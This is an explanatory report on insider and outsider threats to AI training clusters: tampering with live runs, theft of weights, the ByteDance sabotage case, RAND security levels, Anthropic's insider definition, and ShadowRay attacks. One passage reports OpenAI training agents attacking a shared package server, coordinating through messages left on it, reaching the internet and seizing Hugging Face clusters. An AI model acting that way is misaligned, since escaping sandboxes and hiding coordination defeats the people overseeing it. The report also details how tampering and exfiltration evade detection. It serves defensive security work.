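Google's workload security rings are stricter than giving large jobs whole nodes, because they restrict which kinds of work may ever share a machine. The system has four classes of workload. Foundational workloads, such as the services that manage identity and access, run only on dedicated machines. Sensitive workloads, which handle user data or could cause widespread outages, run only on production machines. Unhardened workloads, which include untrusted code, run only on development machines. Hardened workloads, which are support programs that either come from reviewed code or run in a sandbox (a tightly restricted environment), can run on production or development machines.

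Google's Borg clusters normally separate programs with containers, which Google considers a good trade-off between efficiency and security for trusted code. Google's security rings keep untrusted code off the machines where a kernel flaw would do the most damage, mainly to contain attacks that exploit the kernel. Google accepts that one unhardened workload may compromise another on a development machine, as long as the damage stays there.

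Separate groups of machines are harder to keep busy. Google uses hardened workloads to use the spare capacity, because moving a machine between groups means emptying it, rebooting it and running a thorough clean that checks its firmware. Sandboxes can also reduce efficiency by more than 10%, depending on the workload.

Google's rings, as described in June 2024, cover its production services in general and don't fit a training cluster well. A production run would presumably count as sensitive, because it holds valuable weights. A notebook runs code that nobody has reviewed, so outside a sandbox it would be unhardened and could not run on the same machines. But a researcher who wants to examine the new model needs its weights, and copying them to a development machine would put them among the untrusted code that the rings are meant to keep away from them. Google avoids part of this conflict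 by removing shell access for most staff, but a laboratory that wants interactive research on its newest checkpoints can't do so as easily.

### OpenAI's clusters, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Role-based access rules limited what each workload could do, and admission policies controlled the privileges and network access of containers. The network blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which puts a layer of software between the container and the host's kernel.

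The post gives more detail about keeping data inside the research environment than about keeping teams apart. It also says that exceptions, with other controls to compensate, were sometimes vital to research. A month earlier, OpenAI had listed network and tenant isolation among six security measures it was working to introduce, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*.

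By 2026 OpenAI also had to isolate AI agents, programs in which a model writes and runs its own commands. Nanos and colleagues, drawing partly on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, explain how this isolation failed. Agents in training had no direct internet access, but could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. From May, agents attacked that server, left messages for each other on it and then used it to reach the internet. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator control of several of its Kubernetes clusters. Those clusters had no admission policy to refuse containers with excessive privileges.

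An agent carried out this attack, but it applies to shells too because an agent that can run commands has much the same reach as a person at a terminal. The weak point was a service that many isolated workloads shared. Blocking all other connections makes the security of the permitted ones more important.

The technology news site The Stack reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff gave a talk at the start of July 2026, before the attack became public, arguing that microVMs (very small virtual machines) were clearly better than containers or gVisor for running untrusted code. A flaw in a microVM's own kernel does not by itself give access to the host.

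OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made after the attack. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, including code that models write. It has removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and redesigned its network controls so that compromising one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI paused many workloads after the attack, and a significant number were still waiting to move to the new environments when it published the post.

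## What can someone with a shell change in a running job, and would it be noticed?

A researcher who is allowed to log in to a node to debug a run can also alter the run, usually from an authorized account. Stronger barriers between tenants don't prevent this. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on what the researcher changes.

### What can change during a run

| What changes | Trace it normally leaves | Check that would catch it |
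|---|---|---|
| Installed libraries | Files that differ from the released version | Comparing file hashes with a trusted list |
| Configuration | Settings that differ from the reviewed ones | Comparing the settings the job reports with the approved ones |
| Data content | Altered files, entries in the storage log | Hashes of the data files |
| Data order | Nothing in storage | A record of which examples each rank received |
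| Process memory | Perhaps a short pause and an audit entry | The kernel's audit log, or replay |
| Checkpoints | A file that no longer matches its original hash | Checking the hash before loading |
| Processes | A crash or a hang | Scheduler and audit logs |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. If the contents change at all, so does the hash.

Most of the code in a training job comes from outside the team. The program loads PyTorch, the framework most teams use to build and train models, and dozens of other packages from files on the node or in the container image. A Python process normally reads each of these files once, so a change to a library takes effect only when the process restarts, which happens several times a day in large jobs. The altered file stays on disk, and comparing it with the original would reveal the change. Reviewing the team's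 own code would not, because the library isn't in the team's repository.

A training program usually reads settings such as the learning rate from a file when it starts. Many programs also print these settings to the log, but a reader may miss one wrong value among several hundred correct ones. A script that compares the logged settings with the approved version is more reliable.

Someone with a shell can edit the training data files, which changes their hashes, or change the order in which the program reads them, which leaves the files unchanged. The order normally depends on a random seed, a starting number that lets the program repeat the same shuffle. Unless each rank records which examples it received, nobody can tell afterwards whether the run followed the intended order.

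Changes to a process's memory are the hardest to trace, and file checks don't detect them. A person can make them with a debugger, or from a notebook if the notebook runs the training code. The changes disappear when the process ends, but their effect on the weights is saved in the next checkpoint. Linux can record debugger attachments if administrators have turned on the right audit rule. They also need to send the records to another machine, because root can edit the local copy.

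Checking a checkpoint's hash can detect a file swapped between saving and loading. It can't detect tampering with the process that wrote the file, because the hash doesn't show whether the weights were right when the job saved them.

Stopping a process is the most visible interference because the whole job crashes or hangs. The exit code may show that the process was killed, but not who killed it.

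Staff can be slow to notice even drastic acts. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a Beijing company that moved a department to a new server cluster in the summer of 2024 and told its staff they would lose access to the old one. About a month later, an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to the old cluster with his old password and used full administrator rights to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion after 17 hours. By then he had deleted 89 TB, including years of training material, and model training had stopped. Wang said he thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors argued that he was making room for an acquaintance's models. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

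### An accurate record of the wrong model

A simple provenance record uses hashes to identify the inputs and the finished weights, and a signature to show that nobody has edited the record since it was signed. Readers infer that the recorded code, run on the recorded data with the recorded settings, produced these weights, but someone with a shell can make that inference false without changing anything the record lists.

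Training is a long chain of small updates. If w(t) stands for the weights at step t and b(t) for the batch of data at that step, each update has the form

w(t+1) = U(w(t), b(t), settings)

where U is the training code. Suppose that a run has 10,000 steps and that at step 6,000 somebody adds a small change d to the weights in memory. The other 4,000 steps then apply the reviewed code to the approved data with the approved settings, but they start from w(6,000) + d. Every hash in the record is correct. Yet anyone who ran the recorded code on the recorded data from the beginning would get a different model, because the record leaves out one input, which is what the person did at step 6,000.

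Honest changes can also make a model's record inaccurate, as when a researcher lowers the learning rate in a live process because the loss has jumped. ByteDance's update system prevents this for changes made through it by recording each planned change to a run. To cover other changes, the record would need to include every restart, login and debugger attachment as well as the run's inputs.

It also helps to record the hash of every checkpoint as the job saves it. An auditor can then confirm that after each restart the job resumed from exactly the file it had last written. If a model later looks suspicious, the auditor can examine one stretch of the run at a time.

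### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of alleged tampering with live training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which dismissed an intern from its commercial technology team in August 2024. The matter became public in October. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes a message that circulated in WeChat groups on 18 October, claiming that the hacked code had reached more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. It also quotes anonymous GitHub posts by people who said they were the intern's former colleagues, accusing him of attacking the cluster's code for two months. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) cites posts that put the damage at up to $10 million and claimed that he had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless".

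ByteDance confirmed the dismissal the next day. Its statement, quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*, says the intern interfered only with a research project of the commercial technology team and denies any effect on commercial projects, online business or the company's large models. ByteDance also called the stories about 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*.

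ByteDance gave its own version in an internal notice on 5 November. According to 凤凰网科技 (July 2026), the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng, the company accused the intern of writing and altering code to attack the project's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. ByteDance also reported him to his university and two industry integrity bodies, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

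Company insiders said the intern, Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. ByteDance sued, and on 25 November a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted its claim for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode cites legal experts who thought the damages sum was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing power. That sum is about a ninth of the $10 million in the social media posts.

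The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (October 2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in mid-October. Reports differ on whether Tian also forfeits his wages. iThome, relaying an interview with Bloomberg, reported that he loses all his pay on top of the 500,000 yuan, while Tian said on a podcast that the sum equals his three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs. The reports may be counting the same money twice.

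Tian now admits that he interfered with another intern's jobs. On the podcast, released on 12 October 2026, he said this intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. He said he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or stalled the intern's jobs, and had done this by hand about five times over roughly ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning". He also says he never denied his conduct, which conflicts with the insiders' account of 2024. According to 字母榜 (2026), a Chinese technology publication, he said the other intern had administrator rights and so acted more openly than he did.

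His former colleagues responded with a long document. Z Finance (2026), a Chinese business publication, summarises it and cautions that it gives one side's account. The document dates the first trouble to March 2024, in a small image-generation project called LlamaGen, and then describes months of failures in Goku, a much larger video project that ByteDance launched that spring. His colleagues allege changes to the code that sets the random order of the data, to the optimizer (the code that turns gradients into weight updates) and to other parts of PyTorch. An anonymous report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, had already alleged that checkpoints were altered. It appeared after Tian won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for work he led during the internship.

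| Account | Duration | What the interference affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June and July 2024 | One research project's training jobs |
| Anonymous GitHub posts, October 2024 | Two months | The cluster's code |
| *Ethical Challenges*, December 2024 | Five months | At least two projects, including checkpoints |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | LlamaGen and Goku |
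| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days | Another intern's jobs, about five times |

The ruling, as reported, doesn't settle which account is right about the duration or the methods. Three people signed the colleagues' document, and 凤凰网科技 checked their names against their GitHub pages. Two are joint first authors of the Goku work. This supports their identities and that they were in a position to know, but they are also the injured party and wrote partly to warn investors in Tian's new company. By 15 October, Tian had not publicly answered their technical claims.

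### Why tampering looks like an ordinary fault

If the colleagues are right, a skilled team spent more than two months debugging Goku without suspecting that a person was causing the faults. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock. According to Z Finance's summary, one machine in a hundred would produce absurd numbers while the others ran normally. When engineers took the machine out and tested it alone, it passed. At other times a single process quit and left the whole job hanging. The engineers discussed lost network packets and errors in PyTorch's arithmetic.

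Those were sensible guesses, since ordinary faults produce the same symptoms. Tampering adds a few more events to a stream that already contains many.

Goku's jobs at first stopped every two or three days. At the failure rates of Meta's Llama 3 run and the 504-GPU cluster, a job on 100 servers would stop every 2 to 2.6 days without any interference, so the early stops could have been ordinary faults and would have alarmed no one. Later, Goku's jobs lasted only two or three hours after each restart, stopping about 20 times as often. The number of stops then made it clear that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a person, a bug or a bad batch of hardware.

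On a very large job, a saboteur who spread stops out over time would be harder to notice. The Llama 3 run had about 7.8 unexpected stops a day. If such stops occur at random, the total over n days typically varies by about the square root of 7.8n. One extra stop a day adds n stops, which exceeds twice that variation only after about 31 days. Real faults come in clusters, so detection would probably take longer.

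A job that stops is at least visible. In LlamaGen, which used fewer than 100 GPUs, the problem was that the model did not learn. Its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage system. Training recovered when he stopped using the team's shared storage and downloaded the original files again from Hugging Face. Most ideas in exploratory research fail, so a sabotaged experiment can look like a bad idea, and nobody compares a failed experiment with the cluster's fault rate.

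Small changes, on the other hand, often do little. In Redwood Research's *research sabotage in ml codebases*, most of a researcher's attempts to design sabotage failed at first, because changing a single design choice usually shifts an experiment's numbers without altering its conclusion. So a saboteur who wants to change a result may need to make a change large enough for a careful comparison to find. This evidence is about the conclusions of experiments, so it doesn't rule out a small change aimed at one particular behaviour of a model.

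### Which checks would have found it

In the colleagues' account, engineers examined the software on a machine that kept misbehaving and found altered code in its copy of PyTorch on 30 July 2024. File-integrity monitoring can detect such changes automatically by storing the hash of each file in a known good state and raising an alert when the hash changes. If the alleged changes were in library files, monitoring could have flagged the first one months earlier.

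A file monitor has to compare contents rather than dates, because dates can be restored after a file is changed, as the colleagues allege the scripts did. The trusted list of hashes also has to be stored where a person with root on the node cannot edit it. Routine change is a larger difficulty. Researchers install and patch packages all the time, and people soon stop reading the alerts if every installation raises one. Monitoring works far better on production jobs that start from a fixed, read-only container image, where any change to a library is suspicious.

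A variant that takes less work is for each rank to report, at start-up, the hashes of the code files it has loaded. All ranks of a job should report the same list. If 479 of 480 agree, the team knows which node to inspect without needing a trusted list. The comparison cannot catch a change that reaches every node, for instance through a shared image, and a tampered process could report false hashes. It also misses changes made to memory after start-up.

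The team can test the computation by replaying part of it, which means rerunning training from a saved checkpoint on clean machines with the recorded code, data and settings, then comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the two differ by more than expected, something other than the recorded inputs affected the run. This catches changes to memory, data order and libraries without anyone having to guess how the run was altered. The clean machines need fresh copies of the software, because a replay that loads an altered library will reproduce the tampering and the results will match.

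Replaying a whole run takes as much compute as the run itself. A team could instead replay a random 5% of the intervals between checkpoints, which would add about 5% to the compute used. The chance of catching interference in m intervals is then about 1 − 0.95^m, or 5% for a single altered interval, 40% for ten and 90% for 45. Sampling is therefore likely to catch sabotage that goes on for weeks but would probably miss a single act. Replay also requires saved checkpoints. The *K2-Horizon* team usually kept only one checkpoint in 20 for the long term, so a later replay would have to cover 20 times as much training to reach the next saved copy.

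Even a replay of an untampered run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1, but adding the 1 to −100,000,000 first gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting differences grow over many steps. Teams can force a fixed order, which usually slows the computation, or replay the same stretch several times to measure the normal variation. With the second method, tampering smaller than that variation stays hidden.

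A mismatch doesn't identify the cause, because a GPU that silently corrupts data also produces a result that clean machines cannot reproduce. The team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint whether the cause was tampering or a faulty GPU, so the difference hardly matters for the integrity of the model. To find out whether a person was responsible, the team still has to inspect the suspect machine and its logs.

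Running two identical jobs side by side would reveal a difference sooner, even within a few steps, but it doubles the compute used for as long as they run. That is practical for a small experiment or a short test of a suspect node. The copies also have to be independent. If two LlamaGen runs had read the same damaged files, both would have failed, and their matching failures would have suggested that the idea was at fault.

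None of these checks shows who made a change. According to Tian's colleagues, login records did. Apart from the people responsible for the machine with the altered library, only Tian had logged in to it, and when his manager asked why, he said he was studying the code. The next day, the team found scripts in his personal directory that it linked to the earlier failures. The login records pointed to him because he had used his own account on a machine that few others used. If the team had shared a single account, as some do, the records would have shown only that someone on the team had logged in.

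## Could someone with a shell carry off the model weights?

Copying a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged, so file hashes, replay and other checks for tampering would not detect a theft. Researchers can usually read their own runs' checkpoints, so a thief's main difficulty is getting a very large file out of the company before anyone notices.

### Where the weights are, and how they could leave

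A thief may also find the weights outside GPU memory, the shared file system and cloud storage. The weights usually pass through a node's ordinary memory each time the job saves a checkpoint. Nodes may cache a checkpoint on their own disks to restart faster, and evaluation jobs and notebooks load their own copies. Someone who can open one complete copy doesn't need to access the running job.

A thief also does not need the whole checkpoint. It is usually several times larger than the weights because it includes the optimizer's state, which the team needs to resume training but not to use the model.

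*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights attract thieves. They contain the results of very expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights takes only knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and some computing power, at an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone with a shell on a training node would probably find the architecture there too, because the training code defines it.

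According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, has leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak was a theft from a training cluster.

| Route out | How it works | What can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A node sends the file to an outside machine | Approved destinations and a speed limit |
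| Storage copy | A cloud service copies the file to another account | Permissions on the storage and on the job's credentials |
| Removable media | Someone carries a drive out of the data centre | Physical security |
| Screen and laptop | The file travels back through the researcher's own login | Limits on downloads through that connection |

The researcher's own connection is an easily overlooked way to copy out the weights, since SSH can carry files as well as commands and a notebook page usually has a download button. Photographing the weights on a screen is impractical because, at 5,000 bytes per screen and one photograph per second, 1 TB would take more than six years. Removable media are mainly a risk from people who work in the data centre, since most researchers never go near the machines.

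### What a limit on outgoing traffic buys

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours.

| Speed | 1 TB of weights | 100 MB of code | 10 KB of settings |
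|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 0.08 seconds | Instant |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 8 seconds | Instant |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 minutes | 0.08 seconds |

The limit gives security staff time to respond. They are unlikely to stop a 13-minute transfer by hand, but they may well stop one that lasts 22 hours. Still, 22 hours isn't a wide margin. The Beijing company whose engineer deleted another department's files took 17 hours to stop him, long enough for a thief to copy 765 GB at 100 Mbit/s, about three-quarters of the model.

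The limit on outbound traffic has to cover the whole cluster. If each of 60 nodes can send 100 Mbit/s, together they can send 6 Gbit/s, enough to copy out a 1 TB model in 22 minutes. The security team also has to add up traffic over weeks, because 1 TB spread over 30 days averages only about 3 Mbit/s, which could pass for ordinary use.

Large legitimate transfers make it harder to prevent theft by limiting outbound data. The *K2-Horizon* team automatically copied its checkpoints to cloud storage. If a company exempts such transfers from the limit, a thief may be able to use the same route. A copy between two accounts at the same cloud provider may not cross the company's own network boundary, so the storage permissions have to prevent it.

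A speed limit on outgoing data complements a list of approved destinations, such as the one OpenAI described in 2024. The speed limit can restrict how much data passes through an approved connection, which the list does not do. OpenAI's agents later reached the internet through a package server they had permission to use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and gives no figure for the permitted speed. In May 2025, Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even thieves who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected.

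Anthropic said that setting the limits also helped it detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

### RAND's security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights and sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to most top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats. It included a type of attack if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them vouched for unpublished cases. The experts sometimes disagreed strongly, so RAND's ratings of each attack's feasibility are informed judgments. The study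 covers theft and copying but not tampering.

An ordinary shell with access to the weights becomes hard to justify at RAND's level 3, where a key goal is to reduce the risk from insiders such as the company's own employees. RAND also includes "permitted interfaces" at this level, and argues that most uses of weights do not require the ability to read all of them freely. An interface that resists copying could let a researcher run the model or measure one layer without giving them the file.

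If its account can open a checkpoint, a shell gives the kind of free access that these interfaces should replace. A company at level 3 would therefore need to keep shells away from readable weights or tightly restrict what they can read and send. Levels 1 and 2 deal with less capable attackers and leave more room for ordinary logins. Levels 4 and 5 deal with states, which may recruit or coerce an employee, so a company at those levels would have to confine shells at least as strictly as at level 3. A direct login from a laptop to a machine with readable weights is hard to reconcile with level 4 or 5.

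### Code, settings and ideas

A traffic limit does little to protect small files. At 1 Mbit/s, 100 MB of code leaves in 13 minutes, which is how long 1 TB of weights takes at 10 Gbit/s. A file of hyperparameters, the settings for a training run such as the learning rate, fits on two screens, and a researcher can photograph or memorise the important ones. RAND notes that the architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorise and take with them.

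Research ideas can be worth stealing even without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of improvements could train a comparable model with roughly a third of the computing power.

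The study identifies 44 ways to obtain such insights, many of which involve no hacking. Participating experts rated approaches that exploit people, or weaknesses in staffing and procedure, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees reveal information in casual conversation, at conferences and on screens that others can see. Shell access adds to the risk by letting one person see a run's code, settings and results together, but removing it would not stop leaks through conversation.

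Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know a whole method. They define a separate set of five security levels for insights. Level 3 adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and a divided network. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated facilities, government-standard staff vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

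Those restrictions would affect daily work more than guarding the weights does, because the weights can stay in a few central places while ideas move between people. A company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. But a training cluster holds both, so a company that kept its researchers from copying weights while letting them read the code and logs freely would protect the weights and leave the insights exposed.

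### Who counts as an insider at Anthropic

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is separate from RAND's level 3. The ASL-3 security standard aims to make the company highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and some insiders.

Anthropic divided insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access. A sophisticated insider has "persistent access or can request time-limited access". The definition does not mention skill, so a new researcher with a shell on a training node is a sophisticated insider, and so is a colleague who has never logged in there but can request access.

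The 2025 standard covered basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, so it gave no assurance against the people who could most easily copy the weights. Sophisticated insiders still needed a second person's approval to access weights, and Anthropic's traffic limits applied no matter who was sending the data. Anthropic also committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels.

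Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the earlier wording. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision in its published note and did not address this possibility.

In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for research tools that would give no direct access to weights, and for decoy files of fake weights. Decoys are a good way to catch someone exploring shared storage, since no legitimate job has a reason to open them, but they are much less likely to catch a researcher who already knows where their own run saves its checkpoints.

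### The dispute over the definition

The definition became a subject of public argument in November 2025. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) concerns theft by cloud companies rather than by researchers. (The RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out Anthropic's safety commitments.) Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Claude's weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, because customers use the model there. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Since Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams, he concluded that it was probably breaking its own policy.

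He thought an attempt was unlikely, putting the chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic had promised more in the policy than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the May change had put the scenario outside the policy's scope. He counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access. At this level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought security against opportunistic thieves was what mattered.

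Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He read Karnofsky's definition as covering 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He later said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access, and did not know why the policy referred instead to systems that process weights.

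That difference in wording affects which shell users are out of scope. Suppose two people can log in to the same training node. One owns the run and may read its checkpoints. The other maintains the storage software and has an account that cannot open the checkpoints. Under the written definition, both are sophisticated insiders and out of scope. On Karnofsky's reading, only the run's owner is out of scope, so Anthropic would still have to be highly protected against the maintainer.

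Karnofsky guessed that people in the maintainer's position would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he was not confident. Nanos and colleagues demonstrated container escapes at several cloud providers, which shows that such a barrier can fail but is not direct evidence about Anthropic's systems. Both sides agreed that the wording was unsatisfactory, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision.

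### The 2026 versions

Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of revising its definition of an insider. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced fixed lists of required controls for future models with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low. Its main text no longer distinguishes between basic and sophisticated insiders. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The old definition of an insider therefore helped determine whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments.

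Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections for its current models. The accompanying recommendations for the industry call for precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, which Anthropic expects to meet. Neither restores a specific commitment about people who already have access.

The new policy is much stricter about insiders once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams. At that stage, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use their access to cause catastrophic harm. It also recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach that stage as soon as early 2027.

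After version 3.0, Anthropic mentioned no change to the treatment of insiders in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3, and it kept the same outline in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's plans rely more on watching insiders than on shutting them out. According to its public roadmap, the company aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. Such records could help detect a theft quickly, or at least identify who was responsible, but they would not recover weights copied before anyone reacted.

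In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and had given less attention to their physical security. It plans to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon, but has not announced a date for doing the same with the clusters where its researchers train models.

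## How do outsiders get in through notebooks and dashboards?

An outsider can run commands through a researcher's notebook or dashboard if it accepts them from the internet without a login. Attackers constantly scan for such services. In the published cases, they mostly wanted computing power for mining cryptocurrency, or passwords and keys for other systems.

### From private tool to public shell

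Developers of notebooks and cluster dashboards assume users have already passed some other barrier, such as a login to the node or the company network. Without that barrier, the tool runs commands for anyone who connects, so an attacker needs neither a stolen password nor a software bug.

A server program listens on one or more network addresses. If it listens only on the loopback address, it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, which stands for all addresses, it accepts them through every network connection the machine has, including any public one.

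Suppose a researcher starts a notebook on a training node and it listens only on loopback, so the browser on their laptop cannot open it. The safe solution is port forwarding, which carries the notebook's traffic through the researcher's existing SSH login or a similar Kubernetes command. But forwarding stops whenever the connection drops, and every colleague who wants to see the notebook has to set it up too. So the researcher makes the notebook listen on all addresses, and later someone opens the port in the cloud firewall for a colleague working from home. Jupyter still requires its token, but if the researcher switches that off as a nuisance, anyone on the internet can open a shell on the node.

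Sometimes a service listens on all network addresses because a ready-made container image set it up that way, and nobody chose the setting for that cluster. Images often use this setting because a program that listens only on loopback inside a container usually cannot be reached from outside it. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) advises users of the Ray framework to look for the setting in cluster configurations, container images and Kubernetes installation templates. A team that copies a template with this setting onto a more open network can expose the service without noticing.

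### Ray and the disputed flaw

Ray runs any job sent to its network services, and until late 2025 it had no login to verify the sender. The public catalogue of security flaws lists this as CVE-2023-48022.

Ray's maintainers disputed that this was a flaw. They said that Ray belongs in a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that operators must provide security and isolation outside the cluster. They fixed some related problems but did not change this behaviour.

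The maintainers' argument was reasonable, because a service built to run submitted programs cannot stop running them. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, agree that the design is safe on a trusted network with no exposure to the internet. They work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks. They object that many users ignore the warning, and that calling the flaw "disputed" leaves defenders with no fixed version to install. They add that tools that scan code and settings may miss the flaw because the maintainers describe it as a feature.

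Oligo saw attackers using the flaw from late 2023 and published its findings in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from running AI jobs. The scale of this first campaign is unclear. Lumelsky and Elbaz say in one passage that attackers had already compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers, and in another that only thousands were visible at the time. Both can be true only if attackers had compromised a large share of the visible servers.

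### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun as early as September 2024. The attackers searched the internet for Ray dashboards, submitted a job to each one that responded, and then used Ray's scheduler to start their software on every node of the cluster. One victim's cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

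The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. They often took only about 60% of a machine's capacity to avoid notice, and on one cluster Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a process held 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Mining would be harder to hide on a node in the middle of a large training run, because a miner competing for one GPU would delay every collective operation and engineers would look for a slow rank.

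The attackers could do more than mine cryptocurrency. They opened interactive shells, one of which lasted 22 hours, and on some machines added their own SSH key to the root account, which closing the dashboard would not have removed. They also took the password to a company's production database from the settings of a Ray job. One server was attached to a shared file system that held a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers could have stolen models from the compromised machines, but do not report that any were stolen.

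GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. Five days later they were distributing their software from GitHub, and when GitHub removed their account on 17 November, they opened a new one within two hours. A cluster that allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations would have blocked the attackers' shells and their links to the mining services. It might still have let in the software, since research clusters often need GitHub.

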